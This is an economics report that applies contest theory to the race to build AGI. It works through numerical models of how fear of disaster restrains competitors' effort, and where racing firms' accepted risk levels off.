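# Disaster risk and self-deterrence in contests for a large prize

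## Contests for a prize that disaster can destroy

In a contest, several parties spend effort to win a prize, and none of them can recover that effort, whether they win or lose. Elections, lawsuits, wars and patent races have this form. In some contests, more effort also makes it more likely that an accident will destroy the prize, and perhaps the contestants with it. A contestant that sees this danger has a reason to exert less effort. This restraint is called self-deterrence.

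The race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks, looks like such a contest. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies in the race, signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI on a level with nuclear war, as Fortune (2026) recounts. Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). A year later his company was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported. If the danger is real, it is puzzling that it does not restrain the people who warn of it. They may be insincere, but a sincere contestant might race too, and contest theory, the branch of economics that studies contests, can help to work out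 when.

### Turning effort into a chance of winning

The textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests* defines a contest as a situation where several agents compete for a prize through costly actions. In an early landmark paper from 1967, the economist Gordon Tullock argued that the usual estimates of the harm monopolies do left out what firms spend on becoming monopolists, through lawsuits, bribes and lobbying, and that this spending can use up most of the profit. Alexander Graham Bell, for example, faced 600 lawsuits over the telephone patent.

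To calculate anything about such a struggle, one needs a rule that turns efforts into chances of winning. Tullock supplied a popular one in 1980. In its simplest form, a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. If two contestants put in x₁ and x₂, the first wins with probability

x₁ / (x₁ + x₂).

This is a raffle in which each unit of effort buys one ticket. A contestant that puts in 30 units against a rival's 10 holds three-quarters of the tickets but can still lose. Corchón notes in *The theory of contests* that economists have derived versions of this rule from models of patent races and innovation tournaments, so it is more than a convenience. Only relative effort counts, so if both contestants double their effort, their chances of winning don't change. This matters a good deal once effort becomes dangerous.

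The other extreme is the all-pay auction, in which the highest effort wins for certain and the losers still pay. No pair of fixed bids is stable in it. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and one bidder offers 40. The rival offers 41, and the two keep outbidding each other until they approach 100. The bidder about to lose would then do better to offer nothing, after which the leader would do better to offer almost nothing, and the bidding starts again. The solution is for both to bid at random. Two equal bidders each pick any amount between 0 and 100 with equal likelihood, spend 50 on average, and have an expected net gain of zero. Economists describe the range of contests between the raffle and the auction by raising each effort in Tullock's rule to a power. At a power of 1, the contest is the raffle. A higher power makes a small lead worth more, so the power measures the contest's decisiveness.

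### Two contestants, a prize of 100 and no danger

Game theorists predict what contestants will do under the raffle rule by looking for a Nash equilibrium. This is a list of efforts, one for each contestant, such that no contestant could gain by changing only its own effort. John Nash defined it in 1950, generalizing an idea that Augustin Cournot had published in 1838.

Take two equal contestants, a prize worth 100 to each, and effort that costs 1 per unit. Leave disaster out for now. The first contestant's expected payoff is its chance of winning times the prize, minus what it spends:

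100 × x₁ / (x₁ + x₂) − x₁.

Suppose the rival spends 25. The table works out three possible replies.

| Own effort | Chance of winning | Expected payoff | Marginal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 18.6 | 2.04 |
| 25 | 50% | 25.0 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 62% | 21.5 | 0.59 |

The marginal gain is the extra expected prize per unit of added effort. Differentiating the first part of the payoff gives 100 × x₂ / (x₁ + x₂)². The marginal cost is always 1. Suppose the rival spends 25. At an effort of 10, another unit brings in about 2 and costs 1, so the contestant should spend more. At 40, the last unit brought in only 0.59, so the contestant has overspent. The best effort is 25, where marginal gain equals marginal cost.

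The rival faces the same calculation, so its best reply to 25 is also 25. Both contestants spending 25 is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and Corchón proves that it is the only one.

This result is poor for both contestants. Each spends 25 for an even chance of winning 100, so each has an expected payoff of 25. If each spent only 5, the odds would still be even and each would be 20 better off. But the best reply to a rival that spends 5 is to spend about 17, so neither would keep spending only 5.

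In equilibrium, each of n equal contestants for a prize V spends (n − 1)V / n², which is V/4 when there are two. Two contestants would therefore spend 250 each on a prize of 1,000, and $1 trillion each on a prize worth $4 trillion, if they could raise it. Spending rises in proportion to the prize, without limit. A prize ten times as large makes every raffle ticket worth ten times as much, so the contestants keep buying until the extra tickets bring the marginal gain back down to 1. Adding contestants reduces what each one spends but raises the total. Ten contestants competing for a prize of 100 spend 9 each, or 90 in total.

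### When the effort is dangerous

Contest theorists have mostly ignored the possibility that effort might destroy the prize. When analysing equal contestants, Corchón lets the value of the prize depend on effort, but only so that more effort makes the prize bigger. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), Mattias Polborn wrote that he knew of no other contest paper in which effort also changes the chance of disaster, though he discusses a 2016 model of an AI race by Armstrong and colleagues that has a similar trade-off.

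Polborn opens with an example from 1942, when physicists working on the atomic bomb in the United States feared that the explosion might set off a fusion reaction in the air or the sea and end life on earth. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled first thinking that it would be better to live as a slave of the Nazis than to take that chance. He later decided that he would stop if the calculated chance was above roughly three in a million. It came out slightly lower, and the work went on. According to Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, a similar worry contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue a bomb.

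Compton's limit is a clear case of self-deterrence, because the danger of igniting the atmosphere came from the bomb that his own side was building, not from an enemy's threat. Self-deterrence doesn't require anyone to carry out a threat, whereas ordinary deterrence works only if you believe that a rival would carry out its threat to hurt you if you act.

In a contest, self-deterrence is the amount by which a contestant cuts its own effort because more effort would make disaster more likely. If the two contestants above learned that their effort carried such a risk, and each settled on 15 instead of 25, each one's self-deterrence would be 10. Restraint for other reasons does not count. For example, under the raffle rule, a contestant whose rival spends 64 does best to spend only 16 even with no risk of disaster, because its rival is spending so much.

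### The word in nuclear strategy

The term "self-deterrence" comes from Cold War arguments about nuclear weapons. Michaels (2024), in *Rethinking the Relevance of Self-Deterrence*, traces it to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when it meant little more than self-restraint in debates over whether NATO would fire nuclear weapons onto West German soil to stop a Soviet invasion. The political scientist Robert Jervis then used it for states frightened into caution by threats of their own imagining. His example was Britain in the 1930s, which badly overrated the German air force. Richard Ned Lebow widened the term to include the political, moral and psychological consequences that leaders expect to suffer at home.

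Michaels counts as self-deterrence any restraint that comes from fearing something other than what the adversary threatens. In October 1962, for example, President Kennedy worried that the West would lose Berlin if the United States attacked Cuba, although the Soviet Union had made no such threat. The sense used for contests is narrower than Michaels's because it concerns a single feared consequence, but wider than Jervis's because the fear may be entirely accurate.

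The nuclear argument closest to a contest with disaster concerns nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that smoke from burning cities could cause across much of the world. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) estimated that a convincing first strike on the other superpower's land targets would take at least 2,200 warheads and perhaps 4,500, while the climate might collapse after very roughly 500 to 2,000. An attack big enough to succeed would therefore ruin the attacker, even if the victim never fired back. A smaller one might spare the climate, but it would leave much of the enemy's retaliatory force intact. In *Self-assured destruction*, Robock and Toon (2012) argued that an attacker could still ruin itself this way with the smaller arsenals planned under the New START treaty.

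Scouras, Ice and Proper (2023), in *Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk*, conclude that the prospect of nuclear winter has had little or no effect on American strategy, and that no nuclear state appears to have changed its war plans because of it. They give two reasons. One country can do only so much alone to prevent a nuclear winter, since any of the other major nuclear powers could still cause one. The side that seems more afraid of nuclear winter may also be at a disadvantage in a crisis, so each side gains if only the other is afraid.

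Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023) take the opposite view in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*. But ordinary fear of retaliation would also explain why nobody has fought a nuclear war, so the absence of one is weak evidence that fear of nuclear winter in particular had an effect. War plans are closer to what contest theory means by effort, and they seem not to have changed, which is discouraging for one of the starkest proposed cases of self-deterrence.

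### The argument for restraint

Put in general terms, the case for expecting self-deterrence runs like this:

1. Disaster spoils the prize.
2. The contestant's own effort makes disaster more likely.
3. By holding back, the contestant lowers the risk.
4. Losing to a rival is better than disaster.
5. The contestant judges the risk correctly.

So the contestant holds back.

AI executives tend to state the second premise themselves. In a Davos conversation published by the World Economic Forum, Amodei said that if everyone raced too fast for guardrails, there was a risk of something going wrong. The third premise is often the same claim in reverse, but the second can hold without the third when a rival is running the same risk. In Polborn's model, the most reckless contestant alone determines the chance of disaster, so a contestant that is already more careful than its rival cannot reduce that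 chance by taking more care. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Polborn in which firms may keep racing even when AGI has become a losing bet on average, because a disaster would hit them whether or not they took part.

Compton's first reaction was about the strongest possible form of the fourth premise. Many people in 1942 would have disagreed with him about the Nazis, and a contestant that fears its rival's victory as much as disaster has much less reason for restraint.

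As for the fifth, Polborn calls the idea of bounding the risk at just under three in a million "pure fantasy". The real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model, and bomb designers sometimes had the wrong one. An early hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the calculated force because its designers had assumed that one of the lithium isotopes in its fuel was nearly inert.

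Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion is only that the contestant reduces its effort, which could mean by 2% or by 90%. For a prize as large as AGI, the size of that reduction is most of what one would want to know. A larger prize makes winning worth more effort, in proportion to the prize and without limit if the benchmark is a reliable guide, but it also means that disaster would destroy more. Which effect is stronger depends on how steeply the risk rises with effort.

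## The discount on the prize and the restraint on effort

Danger can reduce a contestant's effort for two different reasons. First, a prize that may not survive is worth less, so it justifies less effort. Second, if a contestant's own effort creates the danger, each extra unit of effort puts at risk whatever the contestant stands to gain. Only the second reason, reluctance to add to the risk, counts as self-deterrence.

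### A risk that effort cannot change

If two contestants compete for a prize of 100 under the raffle rule, each spends 25. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an earthquake will destroy the prize before the winner collects it, and nothing the contestants do affects the earthquake. The prize is then worth 80 on average to whoever wins it, so each contestant spends a quarter of 80, which is 20. If a sponsor raised the prize to 125, each would spend 25 again, because 80% of 125 is 100.

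Guigou, Lovat and Treich (2016), in *Risky Rents*, proved a general version of this for contestants who compete for shares of a risky prize. If the contestants are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average outcome, the risk affects their effort only through the prize's expected value, so a contestant who fears an earthquake behaves exactly like one competing for a somewhat smaller prize.

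This discount does little to restrain effort. Effort is proportional to the prize, so a 20% risk cuts effort by only 20%, and the cut disappears if the prize turns out to be 25% larger than everyone thought. Estimates of what AGI would be worth are uncertain by far more than 25%.

The contestants above make even this small cut only because the money they save would still be worth something after the earthquake. If the disaster would destroy their savings too, they would have no reason to hold on to them. *A generalized Tullock contest* (Chowdhury and Sheremeta, 2010) describes a model of war by Garfinkel and Skaperdas in which fighting destroys a fixed fraction of everything the winner would get, including resources not spent on arms. The size of that fraction has no effect on how much either side spends. Similarly, an AI company that expected a disaster to kill everybody would have little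 reason to save its investors' money for afterwards, and a risk it couldn't change might not reduce its effort at all.

### What one more unit of effort puts at risk

Now let effort affect the danger. A contestant wins with probability p. The prize is worth V, the chance that no disaster happens is S, and a disaster would cost the contestant a further fixed loss D. Effort costs C. The expected payoff is

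S·p·V − (1 − S)·D − C.

One more unit of effort raises the chance of winning by p′ and costs C′. It also raises the chance of disaster, by an amount we can call R′. At the contestant's best effort, the last unit brings in exactly as much as it costs, so

S·p′·V = C′ + R′·(p·V + D).

The left side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the discounted prize. The right side is the ordinary cost of effort plus the deterrent, which is the extra risk times everything the contestant would lose in a disaster. That loss includes the expected prize, p·V, rather than the whole of V, because the contestant might have lost the contest anyway. It also includes the fixed loss, which for a company might be its existing business or the lives of its staff. If effort has no effect on the danger, R′ is zero and so is the deterrent, as in the earthquake example.

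The fixed loss enters this condition only as a multiple of R′, so a loss that the contestant cannot make more or less likely has no effect on its effort, however terrible the loss is. A company that gave an asteroid a 20% chance of wiping out humanity would not build AI more slowly for that reason, except perhaps because of the discount on the prize. Similarly, we can't infer much about how Amodei's company should behave from his 25% chance of things going really badly unless we also know how much of that 25% the company could remove by holding back.

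Polborn derives the same deterrent in his model of dangerous technologies. He sets the fixed loss at 1 and has N equal contestants, each with a 1-in-N chance of winning, so each would lose 1 plus one Nth of the prize in a disaster. The main difference is that his contestants bear no direct cost for loosening the limits on the technology (C′ is zero), so only the fear of disaster restrains them. He expects most of his results to hold if a direct cost is added, although a high enough cost would keep contestants from going to the maximum level of danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) has firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, so a firm gains speed by giving up safety work.

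Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use a payoff of the form above, with all three parts. In their model, AI developers buy computing power and split it between performance, which wins the contest, and safety. They couldn't solve the model with a formula, so they computed its equilibria numerically. They tried two versions, one in which any developer might cause a disaster and one in which only the winner can.

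### A worked model

The complete example below shows how large the deterrent might be. It is original to this report, not a model from the literature, and its numbers are hypothetical.

It keeps the raffle rule, the prize of 100 and the cost of 1 per unit of effort. Both contestants are risk-neutral, and one puts in effort x while the other puts in y. If the first wins, the prize survives with probability e^(−hx), where h, the hazard, is 0.01. In other words, each unit of effort removes about 1% of whatever chance of survival is left. After 10 units the prize has a 90% chance of surviving, and after 50 units it has a 61% chance. Only the winner's own effort matters to survival, there is no fixed loss, and the loser gets nothing. The first contestant's expected payoff is

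100 × e^(−0.01x) × x / (x + y) − x.

The contestants are identical, so we can look for an equilibrium in which both choose the same effort. Putting these numbers into the general condition gives

S × 100 / (4x) = 1 + 0.01 × S × 50, with S = e^(−0.01x).

There is no neat solution, but trial and error gives an effort of about 15.0 and a risk of disaster of about 14%. At that point the last unit of effort brings in 1.43, which equals its direct cost of 1 plus an expected loss of 0.43 from the added risk to an expected prize of 50.

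Self-deterrence accounts for only part of the fall from 25 to 15. If the contestants had faced the same 14% risk from an earthquake, which their effort could not affect, the prize would have been worth 86 and each would have spent a quarter of that, or 21.5. The discount on the prize therefore accounts for 3.5 of the fall, and self-deterrence for the remaining 6.5.

| | Effort of each | Risk of disaster | Expected payoff of each |
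|---|---|---|---|
| No danger | 25.0 | 0% | 25.0 |
| Risk that effort cannot change | 21.5 | 14% | 21.5 |
| Risk that rises with effort | 15.0 | 14% | 28.0 |

The split depends a little on the order of the calculation. If we add the deterrent first, effort falls from 25 to about 17.5, and the discount then reduces it to 15. Self-deterrence would then account for about 7.5 of the drop. Taking the discount first gives self-deterrence a smaller share, so it is the more conservative choice.

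The two effects also differ in how much the prize must grow to offset them. When the danger came from an earthquake, a prize of 125 was enough to cancel a 20% risk. In the worked model, contestants who spent 25 each would face a risk of 22%. If the discount were all that held them back, a prize of 128 would be enough to make them spend that much, but the prize would have to be about 257. A bigger prize easily makes up for the discount, but it also gives the contestants more to lose, so it has to grow much further to overcome the deterrent. The next section covers whether it can always do so.

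The danger makes both contestants better off, as the last column of the table shows. Each expects 28, compared with 25 if there were no danger. The risk lowers each contestant's expected prize by 7, but restraint reduces each one's effort by 10, and that effort would mostly have cancelled out the rival's. This result assumes that a rival's effort can't endanger a prize you have won. It also doesn't extend to bystanders, who would suffer from the disaster without benefiting from the reduced effort.

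The danger in the worked model is fairly mild. Polborn uses the survival elasticity to measure how steeply risk rises. This is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when effort rises by 1%. It is 0.15 at equilibrium in the worked model, but 2 in one of Polborn's numerical examples, where survival falls from 60% to 58.8% as the technology's power rises from 100 to 101.

### Other reasons to hold back

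A contestant may hold back because it dislikes gambling rather than because its own effort raises the risk. The contestants in the worked model are risk-neutral, and they still cut their effort by 6.5 to avoid adding to the danger. Guigou and colleagues proved that risk aversion pushes effort below the risk-neutral level even when nobody can change the risk, so risk-averse contestants facing the earthquake would spend less than 20 each with no self-deterrence.

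Making a risky prize still riskier, without changing its average value, does not always make risk-averse contestants reduce their effort further. Guigou and colleagues could guarantee a reduction only under an extra condition, which holds if the contestants are not too risk-averse. Very risk-averse contestants may compete harder, because a larger share cushions them if the prize turns out to be poor. Risk aversion could therefore explain why a company slows down, but it is not a substitute for self-deterrence.

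Impatience is easy to confuse with the discount for disaster risk, because both multiply the prize by a number below 1. A prize that arrives in ten years is worth less today than the same prize next year, just as a prize with an 80% chance of surviving is worth less than a safe one. But impatience is a reason to speed up, because the prize then arrives sooner, while self-deterrence slows contestants down because speed makes disaster more likely.

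*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these in a model of three AI labs racing from the automation of machine-learning engineering to systems that surpass human scientists. For each lab, arriving a month sooner is worth 0.25% of its expected payoff because of impatience, and another 2.5% because of better odds of winning the commercial prize. A lab therefore speeds up until saving another month would also lower the chance of survival by about 2.75%. This is the general condition again, with time in place of money. Impatience accounts for only about a tenth of the incentive to speed up in this example, but the 2.5% depends on a racing speed that Gan assumed, because he chose the strength of the contest to make the model reproduce that speed.

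Finally, self-deterrence differs from expensive effort. In the worked model, the damage of 0.43 per unit works like a 43% tax. If a government instead imposed that tax on both contestants, and an earthquake posed the same 14% risk to the prize, they would again spend 15 each. You could tell the two situations apart by changing the prize, because the tax would stay at 43% while the deterrent would grow with what the contestants had to lose.

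Cheap effort can also hide self-deterrence. Chowdhury and Sheremeta describe a contest that Skaperdas and Gan studied in 1995, in which entrepreneurs borrow money for research and go bankrupt if they lose. Because the loser never repays the loan, each spends a third of the prize instead of a quarter. High spending by a startup is therefore poor evidence that it sees no danger. Measuring its self-deterrence would require knowing what it would have spent if its effort were harmless, which nobody observes directly.

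### Contests in which effort changes the prize

Economists studied contests in which effort changes the value of the prize long before anyone modelled an AGI race. In most of this work, the change is certain and there is no risk of disaster. But a risk-neutral contestant values a prize of 100 with an 86% chance of surviving the same as a safe prize of 86, so much of the reasoning also applies when effort risks a disaster.

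Chung (1996), in *Rent-seeking contest when the prize increases with aggregate efforts*, studied effort that does some good. When regulators fixed American air fares, for example, airlines competed for passengers by offering lavish service, which the passengers enjoyed. Chung proved that under the raffle rule, total effort is still always higher than the level that would be best for the contestants as a group, provided that each extra unit of effort adds less to the prize than the one before.

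Chung argues that each contestant has a reason to push total effort past the level that is best for the group. At that level, a little more effort barely changes the group's net gain, which is the prize minus total effort, but it gives the contestant who supplies it a larger share of that gain. In Chung's example, the prize is twice the square root of total effort. The best total effort is 1, which produces a prize of 2 and a net gain of 1. Two contestants together supply 2.25 and have a net gain of 0.75. As more contestants join, the net gain shrinks towards zero.

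Damianov, Sanders and Yildizparlak, in *Asymmetric endogenous prize contests*, extended this to effort that destroys the prize, as in wars and lawsuits, and to contestants that start from unequal positions. Each contestant still exerts more effort than is best for the group, and the one that starts behind exceeds that level by more. Their proof assumes that the damage from each extra unit of effort stays constant or grows. The survival probability in the worked model doesn't meet this assumption, but the conclusion still holds there. The two contestants in that model would do best to agree on almost no effort, which would give each an expected payoff close to 50. Self-deterrence reduces the waste, but it raises each contestant's expected payoff only to 28.

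Shaffer (2006), in *War, labor tournaments, and contest payoffs*, found that contestants exert less effort when effort damages the prize and more when it improves the prize. This adjustment softens the effect of the change in the prize. When the prize changes linearly with effort, the adjustment leaves their net payoffs unchanged.

This can be checked with the formulas in Chowdhury and Sheremeta, who solved a general two-player contest in which the payoffs from winning and losing can each rise or fall linearly with either player's effort. The table applies their solution to a prize of 100.

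| What a unit of effort does to the prize | Effort of each | Expected payoff of each |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.0 | 25 |
| Adds 0.2, whoever makes the effort | 31.3 | 25 |
| Removes 1, if the rival makes the effort | 20.0 | 20 |
| Removes 1, whoever makes the effort | 12.5 | 25 |

The second row is a linear version of Chung's contest. The third is Chowdhury and Sheremeta's formulation of the contest in Alexeev and Leitzel's *Rent shrinking* (1996), where, for example, spending on a patent race reduces the patent's value. Chowdhury and Sheremeta describe the prize as falling with total effort, but in their formula the winner gets 100 minus both players' spending. The winner's own spending is the usual cost of competing, so only the rival's spending shrinks the prize.

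That makes the fall from 25 to 20 a pure discount. The rival's 20 units reduce the prize to 80, and a quarter of 80 is 20, as with the earthquake. Holding back would not protect the prize, so there is no self-deterrence, and both contestants are worse off. In the last row, a contestant's own effort also does damage, and 75 of the prize is left. The discount alone would reduce effort to 18.75, and the further fall to 12.5 is a counterpart of self-deterrence in a contest without risk.

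The risk of disaster adds a deterrent that grows with the prize. In the table, a unit of effort reduces a contestant's payoff by 1 whether the prize is 100 or a million, so contestants spend the same fraction of a large prize as of a small one. In a contest with disaster, an extra percentage point of risk reduces the expected value of a prize of 100 by 1 and that of a prize of a million by 10,000. The fixed loss represents things outside the prize that a disaster can also take away.

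At least one contest older than Polborn's has this feature. *Rent-Seeking for a Risky Rent* (Onculer and Croson, 2005) studies contestants who resemble interest groups lobbying for public money. A group that wins an allocation may still never receive it, and needs money left over from lobbying to help secure it. Its chance of getting paid equals the fraction of its budget that it hasn't spent on lobbying. Failing to collect the money is mathematically the same as a disaster that destroys the prize and does no other harm.

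In equilibrium, two groups that each have a budget of 30 spend 10 apiece, which leaves the winner with a two-thirds chance of being paid. Unspent money has no other use in this model, so effort has no ordinary cost, and each group would spend its whole budget if there were no danger. All of the restraint is therefore self-deterrence. Each group spends 10 whether the prize is a thousand dollars or a billion, because the size of the prize multiplies both the gain from lobbying and the loss from not getting paid, and so cancels out of the general condition.

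## What happens to restraint when the prize is very large

In the worked model, a larger prize makes the contestants hold back far more, but they still end up taking much more risk. This partly supports both the idea that a big enough prize overwhelms caution and the idea that people with a great deal to lose tend to be careful.

### Raising the prize in the worked model

Only the prize varies in the table below. The hazard stays at 0.01 and the cost of effort at 1 per unit. The third column shows what each contestant would spend if an earthquake posed the same risk, so the gap between the third and fourth columns measures self-deterrence.

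| Prize | Effort with no danger | Effort if the risk came from an earthquake | Effort in the worked model | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 21.5 | 15.0 | 13.9% |
| 1,000 | 250 | 170 | 38.6 | 32.0% |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 1,540 | 48.4 | 38.4% |

When the prize grows a hundredfold, each contestant's effort also grows a hundredfold in the safe contest, but it only triples in the dangerous one. Self-deterrence cuts effort by 30% when the prize is 100, by 77% when it is 1,000 and by 97% when it is 10,000. Even so, the risk of disaster nearly triples over that range. If the prize kept growing, effort would approach 50 without passing it, and the risk would approach 39.3%. This is the risk ceiling, the highest risk that the contestants accept in equilibrium, however large the prize.

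The ceiling exists because the prize multiplies both what a contestant gains from effort and what it loses from disaster. With no fixed loss, the general condition from the previous section is S·p′·V = C′ + R′·p·V. Dividing by V gives

S·p′ = C′/V + R′·p.

The prize now appears only in the term C′/V, where it divides the marginal cost of effort. When the prize is 100, this direct cost of 1 accounts for most of the contestant's restraint. When the prize is 10,000, the last unit of effort brings in 31.8, against a direct cost of 1 and an expected loss of 30.8 from the added danger. When the prize is very large, C′/V is practically zero, so the prize drops out of the calculation. The condition in the worked model then becomes 1/(4x) = 0.01/2, which gives an effort of 50.

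A contestant that can ignore the cost of effort tries to maximize its chance of getting an intact prize, which is its chance of winning times the chance that the prize survives. The size of the prize does not affect this calculation. If both contestants exert 25 units, each has a 38.9% chance of getting an intact prize. One of them could raise its chance to 39.3% by exerting 26 units, so it does. At 50 units each, 1% more effort would raise a contestant's chance of winning by about 0.5% and reduce the chance of survival by about 0.5%, so neither contestant gains by exerting more.

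The contestants get very little for the risk they take. If each exerted 1 unit instead of 50, their odds of winning would be the same and the risk would be 1%.

Self-deterrence offsets a large prize's effect on effort, because effort stops growing while the prize goes on growing. But it doesn't offset the prize's effect on risk enough to make the contest safe. The ceiling on the risk of disaster is 39.3%, about 130,000 times the limit that Arthur Compton set for igniting the atmosphere. A claim that fear of disaster "limits the race" could therefore be true of effort without meaning that the risk is low.

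The ceiling also makes it hard to reduce the risk by shrinking a very large prize. A 90% tax on a prize of 10,000 would reduce the risk only from 38.4% to 32.0%.

### What sets the ceiling

The ceiling on risk does not depend on how dangerous each unit of effort is. If each unit were ten times as dangerous, the contestants would stop at 5 units instead of 50 and still run a 39.3% risk. Polborn found the same thing in an example where risk rises in a straight line with effort: the slope of the line has no effect on the risk that contestants accept. For two contestants under the raffle rule, his formula gives a risk that approaches one-third as the prize grows. Onculer and Croson's lobbying groups also accept a risk of one-third.

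How danger grows with effort matters more. In the worked model, each unit of effort removes the same fraction of the remaining chance of survival. If the exponent in the survival probability instead rises with the square of effort, so that early effort is nearly harmless and later effort is much more dangerous, the ceiling on total risk falls to 22%. It falls to 12% if the exponent rises with the fourth power of effort, and to 5% with the tenth power. The contestants always stop where another 1% of effort would reduce the chance of survival by 0.5%, and when danger rises abruptly they reach that point while the total risk is still low.

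Self-deterrence is therefore most useful when the risk of disaster rises sharply past some threshold, provided that the contestants can see where the threshold is. It is much less useful when the danger builds up gradually, because no single step looks like the one to refuse.

The 0.5% ceiling comes from the raffle rule with two equal contestants. It is higher if a small lead in effort raises the chance of winning by more than it does under that rule, and it can also be higher if one contestant's effort endangers the others. In Gan's model, where three AI labs share the same hazard, the risk of disaster is about 75%, compared with 12% without the contest.

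### A loss that does not grow with the prize

So far the winner has had nothing to lose except the prize. Now suppose that a winner that triggers a disaster also suffers a fixed loss, D. Suppose too that effort costs so little that we can ignore it. A winner then gets S·V − (1 − S)·D on average, and a loser gets nothing and suffers nothing. The equilibrium condition becomes

S × (1 − 2hx) = D / (V + D).

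| Fixed loss | Effort of each | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 39.3% |
| Equal to the prize | 19.6 | 17.8% |
| 9 times the prize | 3.4 | 3.4% |
| 99 times the prize | 0.33 | 0.33% |

Here self-deterrence can make a contest fairly safe, but only if the fixed loss is far larger than the prize. The risk is then roughly a third of V/(V + D), the prize's share of everything at stake. The fixed loss must be about 32 times the prize to keep the risk down to 1%, and about 110,000 times the prize to keep it down to Compton's three in a million.

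The protection also weakens as the prize grows. If the loss is fixed at 9,900, the contestants accept a risk of 0.33% for a prize of 100, 3.4% for 1,100, 17.8% for 9,900, and 38.9% for a million. A big enough prize does overwhelm this kind of caution, although the risk never exceeds the ceiling.

An AI company's fixed loss depends on whose lives it counts. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. If a company competing for a $4 trillion prize counted the lives of all 340 million Americans at that value, its fixed loss would be $3,400 trillion, or 850 times the prize, and it would accept a disaster risk of about 0.04%. If it counted only 5,000 employees, its fixed loss would be $50 billion, little more than 1% of the prize, and it would accept a risk of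 almost 39%.

Both versions of this company believe exactly the same things about the danger. They differ only in whose deaths they count as a cost.

Even the larger figure may be too low. A value of $10 million per life describes how much extra pay people want for a slightly more dangerous job. As Polborn points out, it does not mean that many people would agree to die for $10 million. For a 30% chance of death, they would surely want far more than proportionate compensation.

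### What unlimited wealth is worth

If disaster would kill the contestants, money is a poor unit for comparing the prize with the loss. A prize of $10 trillion is a hundred times as large as one of $100 billion, but it would hardly make the winner's life a hundred times as good. Polborn thinks that almost everybody would refuse a coin toss between winning the prize and causing a disaster, however large the prize. If he is right, the prize can never be worth more than the fixed loss, and the risk in the worked model can't exceed 17.8%.

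Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. In his model, a single planner who wants what is best for everyone decides when to stop using AI, and there are no competitors. AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everybody.

The size of the population cancels out of the planner's decision, just as the prize cancels in the contest, because with more people, more benefit from growth but more lives are at risk. The decision depends instead on the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption. In the United States this ratio is about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. The ratio rises as people get richer, and the planner should stop when it reaches 10, which is the 10% growth divided by the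 1% risk.

How long the planner should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the planner runs the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the accumulated risk of extinction is 33%. If well-being has a maximum, and every doubling of consumption halves the remaining distance to it, the planner stops after four and a half years. People are then 57% richer, and the accumulated risk is 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner should never start in either case.

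Restraint persists when the prize is very large mainly because there is a maximum to how good a life can be. On the scale that Jones uses in the second case, being dead counts as 0, an average American life today as 6, and the best possible life as 7. Even infinite wealth would therefore give an average American only a sixth of what the disaster would take away.

Jones also considers a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone or makes consumption infinite at once. If infinite consumption raised well-being by a sixth, it would justify a risk of extinction of at most one in seven. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually provide much of the same gain, which in his calculation halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%. If the value of extra consumption falls even faster, the limit is 2.6%. If well-being has no maximum, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable, which Jones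 finds unappealing.

His low figures depend on the best possible life being only slightly better than an average American one. The economist Philip Trammell gives a reason to doubt this in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*. He imagines a society, the Golden Horde, whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would probably have found that the benefit of owning more horses soon levels off, but they would have been wrong to conclude the same about wealth in general, because later societies had other things to buy. Estimates based on today's goods could understate the benefits of superintelligent AI in the same way. This is a fair objection to the exact ceiling of 7, but it doesn't show how much higher the true ceiling is.

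### What a longer life is worth

Jones found that longer lives could justify much larger risks. If AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk in the infinite-wealth gamble would rise from 7.1% to about 30%. Even with the faster flattening, it would be about 27%. In his model, extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does, and they are directly comparable with the years a disaster would take away.

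Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, pushes this argument much further. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher known for his warnings about human extinction, so the paper surprised many of his readers. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, the condition in this case being old age. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about another 1,400. Launching it immediately would increase their life expectancy if

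(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success brought only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%.

This calculation values a year of life in the distant future the same as next year, and counts only people who already exist. If people instead discount future years by 3% annually, a rate that Bostrom uses later in the paper, 40 expected years are worth about 18 and 1,400 only about 33, so the limit falls from 97% to 44%. Bostrom also acknowledges that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, which is close to Polborn's point. Bostrom's later models allow for this reluctance.

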